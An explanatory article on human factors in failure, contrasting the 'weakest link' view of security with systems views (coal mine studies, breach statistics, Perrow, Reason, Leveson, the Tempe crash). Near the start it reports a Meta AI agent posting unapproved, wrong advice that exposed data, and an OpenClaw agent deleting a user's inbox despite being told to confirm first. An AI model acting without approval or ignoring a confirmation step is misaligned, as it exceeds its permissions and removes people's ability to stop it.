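# Human factors in AI failure and the idea of the weakest link in security

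## What a sociotechnical view of AI failure is

A sociotechnical system is a combination of people, technology and an organisation whose results depend on how these parts interact. Examples include a hospital ward and a software company whose engineers work with AI systems. Someone who takes a sociotechnical view of an AI failure looks for its causes in what the machine did, what people knew and could do at the time, and the rules and permissions that connected them. Two simpler, competing explanations are that somebody made a mistake or that the AI system was faulty. The ideas behind the sociotechnical view are decades older than present-day AI and come from research on industrial work and accidents. Computer security has a rival tradition of treating people as the "weakest link".

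### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer gave it to an in-house AI agent, a system that can take actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages. The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent analysed the question and posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The reply should have gone only to the engineer, according to the account in The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. The advice was wrong, and Mint's *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data* reported that the employee who had asked the question followed it, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no clearance to see it.

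The exposure lasted almost two hours in most accounts, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives "over two hours". Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, and said nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, focused on the employee's decision. In remarks reported in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by the disclaimer on the post and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton said the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". This explanation implies that the fix is to change the engineer's behaviour through training, a reminder to confirm AI advice with a colleague or the documentation, and possibly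 a reprimand.

The same facts support a case against the agent. It gave wrong advice and published it without the engineer's agreement. Clayton's point that it only answered a question is true as far as Meta's data systems go, but posting to a forum where people look for instructions also has consequences. On this view, the fix is technical. Meta's developers could block the agent from posting until a person approves, and could test its answers to questions about data access before letting staff rely on them.

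A third explanation is that Meta deployed an agent that could post unreviewed advice, and let an employee act on that advice to widen access to sensitive data with nothing to stop the change. This is partly inference, because the press accounts do not describe Meta's permission system. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* gives it some support, reporting that Meta's internal report listed additional, unspecified issues behind the breach. The organisational fix would be to require a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data, or to set off an alarm when many people gain access at once. Futurism reported that Amazon's leaders promised something similar, more oversight of how AI-assisted changes go into effect, after admitting in a March meeting that such changes were disrupting the company's shopping business.

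Outside observers were divided in the same way. ITPro's headline was about an engineer who trusted an agent's advice, while The Information's was about a rogue agent that triggered an alert. *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Meta and its agent as the responsible parties, but not the engineer.

These explanations are compatible. Clayton's sentence has the form "had this been different, the incident would not have happened", and it is very likely true. But the same claim is just as true of the agent's unapproved post, and probably true of the missing second approval, so it cannot identify a single cause. The explanations differ in how much each repair would prevent next time. A better-trained engineer would still work beside an agent that posts without permission. An agent that waits for approval can still give wrong advice in private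 to someone who acts on it. A second approval would catch bad advice from any person or machine, but it would also slow down every legitimate change, and the second person might approve without looking.

### The coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was studying how to raise industrial output without much new equipment. Coal was the country's main source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Eric Trist, a social scientist and founding member of the institute, recalled in his history of the work, *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), that output was not keeping up with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

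Before mechanisation, small teams dug coal by hand from short faces (the face is the exposed wall of coal) and did every part of the job. Mechanised "longwall" mining replaced the short faces with a very long one and divided the work among three shifts. One shift cut under the coal and broke it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and another moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. Each man had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects in a 1951 paper. No team could see the whole task any more. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to the paper by the podcast Talking About Organizations, poor morale, infighting and blame followed even though the method was more efficient.

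Bamforth had also found an exception when he visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, used machinery but worked in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and largely managed themselves. The men had proposed the arrangement, with their union's support. Trist saw few accidents, little absence and high output there, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual problems. He concluded that machinery does not determine how people work with it, and in 1950 he proposed treating a work organisation as a "socio-technical system" made up of people and equipment. In his view, both output and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit together.

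The Haighmoor was a weak test, since the new seam also differed from the old ones in its technical conditions. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, later reported a closer comparison from the Durham coalfield. It covered two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face 38 men worked in separate task groups, each with its own pay. On the "composite" face 41 men formed one team, rotated through the jobs and shared one wage.

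| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Working time lost to tasks outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, all reasons | 20.0% of shifts | 8.2% of shifts |
| Absence through accidents | 6.8% of shifts | 3.2% of shifts |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the shovelling shift | 69% | 5% |

The researchers' account of the conventional face is more useful for studying failure than the totals are. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who moved the conveyor afterwards. Work that one group made for another took up a quarter of all time at the face. The pit paid for that work too, so nobody had a reason to complain.

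Trist and colleagues did find carelessness, and called it that. A manager could have been right that a particular man had set timber carelessly. But men in the same jobs on the composite face set the timber in straight lines, because they shared the wage and might be on the shift that had to deal with the result. Punishing the careless man would have left the next man with the same reasons to be careless.

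The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces, and they differed in pay as well as in how the work was organised. On the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on output, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pay. The composite face also had thicker coal, so the researchers measured each face against its own estimated potential. The composite face reached 95% and the conventional face 67%, before any allowance for the conventional face's poorer haulage.

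The method did not spread despite its good results. The regional coal board stopped the Haighmoor research because, Trist wrote, its members feared the shift in power that self-governing groups would bring. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but had other priorities. In the 1970s an American mine tried a self-governing section. Safety and output improved, but the mine failed to extend the arrangement to its other sections because the miners there resented the privileges of those in the experiment. Organisational changes often move authority from one group to another, so people resist them in a way that they don't resist training courses.

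### Terms

*Human error* is an action that the person did not intend, or that took the work outside accepted limits. Researchers distinguish slips, in which someone carries out a sound plan wrongly, from mistakes, in which someone carries out an unsound plan as intended. The Meta employee made a mistake in this sense. The distinction matters because an "Are you sure?" prompt can help someone who pressed the wrong button, but does little for someone who meant to press it.

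The *operator* is the person who runs, supervises or approves a system's work at the moment it acts. At Meta, the agent's operator was the engineer who had invoked it. Clayton faulted a different person, the colleague who read the answer and was operating the data systems.

A *latent condition* is a weakness that earlier decisions have left in a system and that stays harmless until it combines with other events. The agent's ability to post without review is an example. As long as the agent's answers were right, posting without approval would have seemed convenient.

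A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does. Both the approval and the ability to stop the system can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway. Mint quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction looked like an approval step, but the agent could act without her answer. Even when a system does have to wait for approval, people who must approve a great many requests can become less careful, a problem called approval fatigue.

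A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether the Meta incident was a near miss depends on what counts as harm. Engadget cited a source who saw no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public, and added that this may have been luck. If harm requires such use or disclosure, the incident was a near miss on this account. The AI Incident Database, however, treats the exposure itself as a harm to Meta and its users.

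*Resilience* is a system's ability to keep working, adapt and recover when something unforeseen happens. When the work fell badly behind, for example, the composite team in Durham finished the most crucial tasks and left the rest for later. They went 65 weeks without losing a day's cut, while the team on the conventional face went 12 weeks, with regular reinforcements from management.

### Hindsight bias

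People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee and how clearly wrong the choice that led to it was. This hindsight bias affects almost every judgement of human error, because investigators usually look for errors after something has gone wrong.

Readers of accounts of the Meta incident know from the start that the advice was bad, but the employee didn't know this when they followed it. They had asked a question where staff usually ask such questions and received an answer, labeled as AI-generated, that evidently seemed good enough to try. If the answer had been correct, the same action with the same amount of checking would have solved a problem quickly, and nobody would have called it an error. A fairer test would consider only what the employee could have known beforehand, such as whether Meta had a rule about verifying AI advice before changing access to data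 and how often such answers had been right. In the remarks quoted, Clayton doesn't mention any rule that the employee broke.

The employee may still be at fault. Some actions are reckless even given only what was known at the time, and changing access to sensitive data based solely on a bot's output may be one of them. Hindsight also distorts the case against the company. After a breach, the need for the missing safeguard looks obvious, but any large firm has many such gaps, most of which never cause harm, and its managers had to decide which to close without knowing which one would lead to a breach.

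### Three positions and four questions

The literature on accidents and security contains three positions on the role of people in a system. The weakest-link position is that a system is only as secure as its least secure part, which is usually a person. Those who hold the systems position treat the person's act as one event in a larger failure that earlier decisions, technology and incentives made possible. Some of them, the theorists of "normal accidents", add that certain systems are so intricate that serious accidents will happen however careful the staff are. Researchers who hold the third position see people as a source of safety. They point to all the days when nothing goes wrong, and credit operators with noticing and correcting problems that no designer foresaw.

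The three camps disagree on four factual questions. Did the people involved, the organisations around them or the models cause the AI incidents of 2026? Does a human in the loop catch an AI system's mistakes, or mostly approve them? Does security training make an organisation safer? What does it take to build resilience around operators, so that one person's wrong decision does less damage, and does it work where organisations have tried it?

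## The case that people are the weakest link

An attacker can choose which part of a company to attack, so the company has to defend every part. It can encrypt its data and put the same firewall in every office, but its staff still need to open messages, read files and reset passwords. An attacker who persuades one of them to misuse that access doesn't need to break the encryption. If the attempt fails, the attacker can try another employee the next day with a better story. The company can't correct all its employees' judgement at once, the way it can patch their software. This is the strongest form of the weakest-link argument, and it doesn't assume that employees are stupid or lazy.

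### From Schneier and Mitnick to the present

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, came to the idea through consulting work. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), he wrote that the weak points of the systems he examined lay in the hardware, the software, the networks and the people, and had nothing to do with the mathematics. He repeated the slogan "Security is a chain; it's only as secure as the weakest link." In a chapter called *The Human Factor*, he asked readers to imagine a computer system with every technical problem solved. The system would still have to interact with its users, and people "often represent the weakest link in the security chain".

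Kevin Mitnick reached the same view as an attacker. In 2000, after nearly five years in jail for hacking, he told a US Senate panel that he had rarely needed a technical attack because manipulating people over the telephone worked so well. In testimony quoted by the business magazine CFO, he called corporate spending on firewalls and encryption "money wasted" because it did nothing about the weakest link. *Security's Weakest Link*, the opening chapter of his book *The Art of Deception*, describes a company with the best technology, good guards and staff trained so well that they lock up every secret before going home. Mitnick considered that company "still totally vulnerable". His claim is harsher than what most people now mean by the phrase, since many of them recommend training as the cure.

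Schneier wrote that people are "often" the weakest link, and his chain had technical links as well as human ones. Later writers tended to drop the qualification, even though Anne Adams and Angela Sasse had argued against blaming users in *Users are not the enemy* (1999). *The People Problem* (Wittkop, 2016), a chapter of a security textbook, called it "widely accepted" that people are weaker than process or technology. Security trainers are prominent among those who hold the view today. *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), from SANS, a large training institute, describes people as the greatest risk to an organisation. Some academics agree. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 50 human factors in security, calls the human factor the field's "most exploited vulnerability". Companies that sell training profit from this belief, which is a good reason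 to check their numbers but doesn't show that they are wrong.

Academic research on people in security has mostly studied ordinary users. *Human Factors in Security Research* (Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues, 2021) screened 6,606 papers from 14 conferences held between 2008 and 2018 and found 557 that studied people directly. The yearly number rose from 21 to 88. Only 48 of the 557 studied experts, the people who build and run systems, although one administrator's wrong setting can expose thousands of users. The review left out workshops, where more such studies appear, but that seems unlikely to explain an imbalance of more than ten to one. Kaur and colleagues described the weakest-link view as the field's "status quo approach" and found that papers on experts commonly treated human error as a root cause to remove. Safety researchers, by contrast, try to design systems that still work when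 people make mistakes.

### When the weakest link decides

The weakest-link rule is only one way that individual efforts can combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for public goods, which benefit a whole group whoever contributes to them. The group may get the sum of its members' contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with the defence of a city. The sum matters if the strength of the city wall depends on all the work put into it, the smallest effort matters if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and the largest matters if the city has several walls and its safety depends on the highest.

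Suppose three builders put in 5, 5 and 1 units of work. If one of the builders who has done 5 units does one more, the total rises from 11 to 12 and the largest effort from 5 to 6, but the smallest stays at 1. The extra work therefore achieves nothing under the weakest-link rule, which counts only the smallest effort.

The way individual efforts combine affects how much effort people choose to make. In Varian's model, person *i* gains *vᵢ* if the system works and bears a cost of *cᵢ* for each unit of effort *xᵢ*. The chance that the system works is *P(F)*, where *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts. Each person picks the effort that makes *P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ* as large as possible. Under the sum rule, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost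 sets the limit, because nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest effort. Any shared level of effort up to that limit is stable. Staff who expect their colleagues to be careless therefore have little reason to be careful, so an office can stay careless even if everyone in it would prefer that all of them were careful.

Varian also found that when people's costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very costly. When all the members are identical, the effort they choose doesn't depend on how many there are.

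Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule to apply where each person has a veto over the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. Employees are the weakest link in this economists' sense only in systems where any one person's mistake is enough to cause the loss and nothing later stops it. An example is a firm where every employee's password opens the customer database. A firm that requires a physical security key as well as the password is closer to the city with several walls, since the attacker must get past the stronger barrier. The rule also changes if one employee's report is enough for the security team to delete a fraudulent email from every inbox, because then the most alert person protects the rest.

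### The arithmetic of 200 employees

Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with a 2% chance of falling for a fraudulent email, and the attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that all 200 resist is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding.

| Chance that a given employee falls for it | Average number who do, out of 200 | Chance that at least one does |
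|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |

These numbers support the claim that people leave a company exposed, but they also weaken the case for fixing the problem by improving employees one at a time. A training course that halved every employee's chance of error would be a remarkable success, and the attacker would still get in 87% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require employees who failed only about once in 1,900 emails. Even then, the attacker could send more emails. Ten rounds against staff with a 0.1% chance of error succeed about as often as one round against staff with a 1% chance.

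The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that employees are deceived independently of one another, since a convincing email may deceive many people and a clumsy one nobody. If half of all fraudulent emails deceived 4% of staff and the other half deceived no one, the average would still be 2%, but a single email would succeed only about half the time. Halving the error rate also does more good where damage grows with each person deceived. If the company has to clean up each compromised mailbox separately, it will have two to deal with on average instead of four.

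The assumption that one success is enough matters most when choosing a remedy. Suppose a second login check independently stops nine out of ten attackers who have obtained a password. The attacker's chance of success with each employee then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the overall chance falls from 98% to 33%. Training that reduced the individual error rate by the same amount would do just as well. On this calculation, the choice between technology and training depends on which can deliver a tenfold reduction and sustain it when the staff are tired.

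### What the breach statistics count

The most prominent current figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It found an unintentional "human element" in 62% of them. The figure was 60% the year before, a difference Verizon considers too small to analyse.

The human element includes several things. DomainTools's summary of the 2025 edition lists credential abuse as the largest component at 32%, followed by social actions such as phishing at 23%, errors at 14% and interaction with malware at 7%, with some overlap. Credential abuse means an attacker used somebody's login details. The owner may have typed the password into a fake page, but the attacker may also have taken it from another company's breached database without any recent action by the owner.

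The definition has also changed. The 85% figure that SANS (2021) reported included intentional misuse of access. By 2024 Verizon counted only non-malicious involvement, which Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) put at 68%. The drop from 85% to 62% therefore can't show that employees have become more careful.

Many people quote a higher figure, saying that human error causes 88% of breaches. This appears to come from reports that British organisations made to the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's privacy regulator, in 2017–18. Kroll, a risk management firm, obtained the data through a freedom-of-information request and counted 2,124 reports of human error and 292 deliberate cyber-attacks, which makes the human-error share 88%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Breach Reports Jump 75% as Human Error Dominates*,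 the largest groups were data emailed to the wrong person (447), data posted or faxed to the wrong person (441) and lost or stolen paperwork (438). About two-fifths of the "human error" reports therefore involved post, fax or paper. Kroll's text, which Conventus Law (2018) reproduces, compares only incidents whose type was specified. The Register (2018) gives the regulator's total for the year as 3,156, which would make the share 67%.

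Later sources left out the details behind the 88% figure. Tessian, a company that sold email security software, applied it to data breaches in general in *Why Do People Make Mistakes?* (2019), citing a news article about the British reports in a footnote. In 2020 Tessian published another report with the help of Jeff Hancock, a professor at Stanford University. Sjouwerman then wrote in *Stanford Research* (2021), a blog post for the training company KnowBe4, that researchers from Stanford and a security firm had traced 88% of all breaches to employees' mistakes. This is very likely Kroll's number again, since Tessian had used it in 2019. In 2025 Desolda and colleagues still cited "almost 88%" as an empirical finding.

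The share of breaches blamed on people depends heavily on what counts as human error. CybSafe, a British security company, used the same regulator's data to attribute 90% of the breaches reported in 2019 to human error, according to KnowBe4's *Most British Breaches Traced to Human Error* (2020). But 45% of those breaches involved phishing, so CybSafe seems to have counted falling for a deliberate attack as human error. In a survey of 1,047 American business leaders reported in Alsop's *Humans are the weak link* (2024), human error accounted for only 35% of breaches, with 23% from phishing and 12% from employee mistakes.

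Even a perfect count of the breaches that involve people would not show whether people caused them. Verizon finds people involved in 62% of breaches, third parties such as suppliers and software vendors in 48%, and ransomware also in 48%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because one breach can involve all three. None of them shows how many breaches a company would have prevented by changing that factor alone, or how hard the change would have been.

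Which weaknesses count as human is also partly a matter of convention. Excluding breaches due to errors and insider misuse, 31% of those Verizon studied began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. This made vulnerabilities the most common way in. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known, actively exploited vulnerabilities in their systems. An unpatched server counts as a technical weakness and a click on a bad link as a human one, even though somebody decided what to patch first or had no time to patch it. A strict believer in the weakest-link view could count many of the unpatched servers as human failures. That would raise the percentage of breaches attributed to people, but "people" would then include the managers who set the budget for repairs, and training staff to spot fraudulent emails would not fix those servers.

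### Marks and Spencer

In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Its chief executive, Stuart Machin, blamed the breach on human error. He said the attackers had used deception to get in through a third party and had not found a weakness in the company's own systems. The chairman, Archie Norman, later told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had impersonated a particular person and had that person's details.

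If Machin's account is right, the attackers found a person easier to get past than the technology, as Mitnick described in 2000. Verizon calls this method pretexting. The attacker invents a situation and usually deals with the victim live, often by telephone. Pretexting began 6% of the breaches in the 2026 data, including a significant number of high-profile ransomware cases. Phishing courses are poor preparation for it. Help-desk staff are there to help, so they need rules specific to their job to teach them when to refuse a plausible caller.

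The person who believed the impersonator was involved, but whether that person caused the breach depends on facts that Machin and Norman left out of these statements. An employee who skipped a required identity check made an error, while one who carried out the check and found that the caller could answer every question followed a procedure that was too weak. Neither case explains how the attackers got from one successful deception to the systems behind the online shop. "Human error" may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for a chief executive because it suggests to shareholders that the company had spent enough on security.

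In Varian's analysis of liability, making people pay for every failure does not in general produce the right amount of care when a system's security depends on its weakest link. A negligence rule can, because an authority sets a standard of care in advance and only those who fall short of it pay. By that reasoning, an employer that wants blame to make its staff more careful has to tell them beforehand exactly what they must check.

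### What AI-written deception changes

A language model can write a fluent, personal message in any major language at almost no cost, so advice to look for spelling mistakes is much less useful than it was. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than it costs the attacker. If the attacker's relative cost falls below the defender's, the attacks continue and the defender has to do everything possible. Falling costs for attackers could therefore have little effect until they pass that point, and then a large one.

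There is still no evidence of such a change in phishing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI-assisted techniques these users sought for getting into a system, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may help less skilled groups write competent messages without making them more successful against organisations.

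The number of attacks can grow even if the share stays constant, and Verizon's data leave out fraud against private individuals. The data also cover breaches only up to October 2025. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), acknowledges that they predate the latest frontier models. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about attackers using AI to exploit unpatched software than about employees becoming much worse at recognising fraudulent emails.

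### Restrict, train, monitor, automate

Limiting what each person can give away suits this problem best because it works even after someone has been deceived. Attackers abused login details at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so a second login factor would hinder many different attacks. Removing access that people don't need would too, but companies find this hard. In one set of cloud suppliers, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months. Cloud services have so many detailed permissions that staff can rarely work out which ones a colleague could do without.

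The best reason for training is that some fraudulent messages will get past any filter, and then only the recipient can notice them. People have room to improve. In an experiment by the psychologists Helen Jones and John Towse, which Tessian describes, participants judged two-thirds of emails correctly on average and did somewhat worse with a five-minute limit. None of the more than 200 participants judged every email correctly, so there may also be a ceiling on how well people can do. Trials of phishing training in real workplaces, covered in a later section, are a better guide to what courses achieve.

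Monitoring can catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In Tessian's survey of 1,000 British employees, 52% said they had sent an email to the wrong person, the error at the top of Kroll's list. Tessian's software learns whom each employee normally writes to and warns the employee before an unusual message goes out. The warning comes when the employee is deciding whether to send the message, by which time they may have forgotten a course taken months earlier. Employees' use of AI services gives companies another reason for monitoring. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used such services on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Two-thirds of users did so through accounts their employer did not control, and the material they most often submitted was source code.

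Automation goes furthest because it can remove an employee's chance of error, which training only reduces. A password manager, for instance, compares a website's address with the one it has stored and won't offer the password to a fake site, however convincing the page looks. It does this as reliably for the two-hundredth employee as for the first. But people still have to build and configure the automatic system. Researchers have studied these experts least, and one of their errors can affect every user. The system can also fail in its own way, as Meta's AI agent did when it gave wrong advice.

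## The case that failures come from the whole system

Safety researchers once held something close to the weakest-link view. As heavy machinery spread through factories in the early twentieth century, managers tried to prevent injuries by writing rules and punishing workers who broke them, and psychologists searched for "accident-prone" people. In *Learning from safety science*, Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues (2023) compare these ideas with modern ones in computer security, such as research on which employees are easiest to deceive. From the 1940s, safety researchers turned to the worker's tools, and later to the organisation. Ebert and colleagues argue that much of security still resembles safety science before that change.

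Charles Perrow, James Reason, Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson each developed an influential account of how a whole system fails. They disagreed about what has to go wrong besides an operator's mistake, and so about what an organisation should change.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open. The control-room light for that valve showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed it had shut. Cooling water was escaping from the reactor, but an instrument reading made the operators think there was too much, so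 they cut back the emergency supply.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such events to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack between steps, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in the timetable can usually wait a few days. An assembly line is fairly tightly coupled but simple, and when it stops, everyone can see where. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design, not that they are common.

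Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each new alarm or backup is also a new part that can interact with the rest. He also thought it was hard to organise staff for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need people who follow a drilled procedure without delay. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

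### Reason's layers of defence

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason separated active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work, and latent conditions are the problems behind those acts, such as understaffing, time pressure and poor equipment. Organisations place several defences between a hazard and the harm it could do, and every defence has gaps. The defences are usually pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, and harm gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. The operator's error is often the last gap to open, and the others may have been there for years.

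Extra layers are as effective as the picture suggests only if they fail independently. Suppose three people check every change to a company's database, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the dangerous changes, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that everyone is rushed 5% of the time and that each checker then misses 60%. For each checker's overall rate to stay at 10%, the rate at other times must be about 7.4%, since 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.10. The share of dangerous changes that all three miss is

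0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.95 × 0.074³ ≈ 0.011,

or about 11 in 1,000. An auditor who measured each checker separately would still find a 10% miss rate, and would underestimate the danger by a factor of eleven.

| Arrangement | Dangerous changes that get past every check, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 1 |
| Three checks, everyone rushed 5% of the time | 11.2 |
| Four checks, everyone rushed 5% of the time | 6.5 |
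| Three checks, everyone rushed 2.5% of the time | 5.8 |
| Three checks, during the rush only | 216 |

About 97% of the dangerous changes that slip through do so when people are rushed. A fourth checker would cut the risk tenfold if the checkers were independent, but here it cuts the risk by only about two-fifths. Halving the time people spend rushed would reduce it slightly more. The last row matters most for security, because an attacker can choose when to strike. One who waits for a busy day, or creates the rush with an urgent phone call, gets past all three checks more than a fifth of the time.

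*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism is fair to anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates together, but less fair to Reason's idea of latent conditions, since a condition such as understaffing can open holes in several layers at once.

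### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Reason's account doesn't explain why the holes tend to grow. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an answer in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as happening inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if costs cross the first, staff can't keep up if effort crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to reduce effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

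In this account, safety erodes through small steps that save time or money and usually succeed, without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Having several defences hides the loss of safety, because when someone skips one check, the others still hold. For example, if a team that handles 20 dangerous changes a year drops one of its three independent checks, the expected rate of failures rises from one in 50 years to one in five, but the team could easily go several years without seeing any difference.

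The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. She called it the "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a degraded condition as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, when the seals on the booster rockets were less reliable, but, as Kroll and colleagues recount, pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

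Rasmussen's theory suggests that a campaign telling staff to be careful will work for a while and then fade, because the pressures of cost and workload remain. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people approaching it and to give them practice in recovering when they get too close. His account explains accidents better than it predicts them. Most organisations are under pressure to save money and effort, and the theory doesn't show how close any of them is to the boundary.

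### Leveson's failures of control

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved furthest from the idea that an accident means some part must have broken. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A control structure of people, rules and machines has to enforce a set of safety constraints, such as "the train must not move with its doors open". An accident happens when it fails to enforce one of them.

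Every controller in the chain, whether a person, a program, a company or a regulator, issues instructions to the level below and receives feedback from it. Each relies on a picture of what is happening below, which Leveson calls a process model. Control becomes unsafe when a controller omits a necessary action, takes a harmful one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon. The cause is often a process model that no longer matches reality because feedback was missing or misleading, as with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

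All this can happen while every component works as specified. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The leg sensors behaved as their engineers expected and the software followed its requirements, so an investigator looking for a faulty part, or a hole in a slice, would have found little.

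Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), begins with the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it. The investigator then maps the control structure and asks what each controller was responsible for enforcing, what feedback it had, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Next, the investigator looks for problems that run across the whole structure before recommending changes.

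### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described what happened in unusual detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report doesn't use Leveson's method, but it contains most of the facts needed to apply it.

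The loss was a pedestrian's death. The constraint was that the car had to slow down or stop for anyone in its path, including a person crossing where there is no crosswalk. The software and the operator controlled the car, Uber controlled both, and Arizona controlled the conditions under which Uber could use the state's roads.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down, as she had been since about 6 seconds before impact |
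| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; no predicted path crossed the car's | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detected a bicycle directly in the car's path, an emergency, and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
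| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began steering left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The operator's job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her main feedback was the view through the windscreen. A police officer who drove the same car to the site a few nights later could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The software gave her no warning when it suppressed braking, and its alert came a second later, too late to help.

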